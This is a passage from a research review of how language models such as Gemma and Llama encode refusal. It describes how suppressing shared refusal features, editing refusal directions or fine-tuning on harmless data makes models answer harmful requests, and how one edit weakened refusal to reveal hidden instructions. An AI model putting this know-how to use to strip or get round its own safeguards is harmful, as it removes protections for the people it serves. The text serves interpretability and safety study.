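An edit aimed at one category affected the others more than 90% as much as its target. The experiment's design explains part of this effect, so the result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. The edits removed the original planes, which still contained the general difference between refusing and complying, so any edit was bound to affect every category. That probably also explains why the effects on other categories were largest in Gemma, where the remaining overlap was smallest. The models also only had to state whether they would refuse or comply and add a short sentence, not answer the request.

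In Gemma, removing the plane for deception strongly changed decisions about sexual content, but removing the plane for sexual content had little effect on other categories. Damage to refusals of fraud might therefore spread to refusals of sexual content in this model, but not the other way around. The pattern differed in the other models, and the test set had only about twenty requests per category.

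Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture. These are second, smaller networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as violence or legal warnings, by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for the features behind refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They covered seven harm categories and left out four that the models refused less reliably, including malware and political campaigning.

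Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama contributed to refusals in every category, while others were specific to some categories. Suppressing the common features led to more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones, even in the specific features' own category. The specific features mattered mostly because they activated the common ones. Suppressing the specific features reduced the common features' activity by about half in both models, while suppressing randomly chosen features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

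In this account, subject-specific features detect harm and pass a signal to a common set of features that produces the refusal. Joad and colleagues also found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a longer list of specialised ones. Safeguards could then fail together if training damages the common features, or separately if it damages the connection between one subject's features and the common set.

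When Yeo and colleagues suppressed common and specific features together, requests about adult content and child abuse yielded the fewest harmful answers in both models. They suggest that these requests were especially extreme. Or the models may have been less able to write such material. The test counted harmful answers, so it would have scored a poor attempt the same as a refusal.

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that some refusal in a much larger model survived every internal edit they tried, mostly for violence, sexual content and hate. This finding counts against any simple ranking with sexual content as the weakest category, and it agrees with Park and colleagues, who found the strongest residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence.

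Refusals can also fail almost independently of each other when the reasons for them are different enough. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests, such as those about drugs and weapons, with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. One edit to Gemma-2-9B lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left the rate for questions about the model at 100%. Another edit lowered the rate for questions about the model to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

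These figures come from at most twenty prompts of each kind, and the second edit mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers without making the model reveal more. A question about hidden instructions is also not harmful in the way that a request for a weapon is. The experiment shows that a model can refuse through more than one mechanism, but it does not show that models use separate mechanisms to refuse fraud and sexual content.

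### What fine-tuning changes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Activations at the end of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer, clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction made a model refuse harmless requests, but it generally still judged them harmless when asked. Fine-tuning intended to make models accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

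Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned models extend this result to harmless training data. In models whose refusals had weakened, the original probes still detected harmful requests at the end of the prompt. Just before the answer, they separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly. The more refusal had weakened, the smaller this separation was (rank correlation −0.87).

The requests that a model fulfilled had moved furthest towards the harmless side. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, the median position just before the answer was 0.39 for fulfilled requests and 0.62 for those the model still refused. At the end of the request, the fulfilled ones were still at 0.95.

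The requests' original positions did not predict well which ones the fine-tuned model would fulfill. When one fulfilled request was paired with one refused request, the original model's scores identified the fulfilled one in 45% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned model's scores did so in 70% to 96%. The requests that the model began to fulfill after fine-tuning were therefore not mainly those that the probe had already placed near the border. If the same is true of whole categories, differences in how firmly a model first refused them can explain only part of the order in which refusal weakens across them.

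On requests from sources the probes had not seen, weakened models kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request, so recognition was not always fully intact. Just before the answer, new probes fitted to the weakened models found 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the old probes, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the activations stored the information. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse at that position, though its decline followed the loss of refusal less closely.

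Cao and colleagues fitted their probes to harmful requests of all kinds together, so the probes probably respond mainly to the signal that the categories share. The part of the signal specific to fraud or adult content could weaken without changing the probes' output much. The finding that recognition survives is therefore well supported for harm in general but not for each category's own signal. The experiment also doesn't show that the change just before the answer causes the loss of refusal.

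Guo and colleagues found some causal evidence by copying activations between a safe model and its fine-tuned version. The final layer had the greatest influence on whether the model refused or complied. That result is partly guaranteed, because the next word follows almost directly from the final layer's activations. Cao and colleagues found that the change began in earlier layers, and in five of their eight models it was visible by halfway through the layers.

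Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. In the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. It was also concentrated in fewer directions than for science answers. Before safety training, the most important direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. If refusals depend on only a few directions, that would help explain why harmless training can weaken many categories at once, and why a few safety examples can restore refusals.

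Some of this concentration is expected, because safety training mainly affects the first words of an answer, and refusals in every category tend to start with the same words. The measurements also combined all harmful requests, so they can't distinguish one route shared by all categories from several routes that join just before the first word.

Training can affect individual requests unevenly. Cao and colleagues tracked three requests as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on general instructions, measuring where each fell on the scale from harmless to harmful just before the model answered. A request about stealing personal information for fraud stayed at 0.99, and the model refused it. A request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a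 warning instead of its usual refusal.
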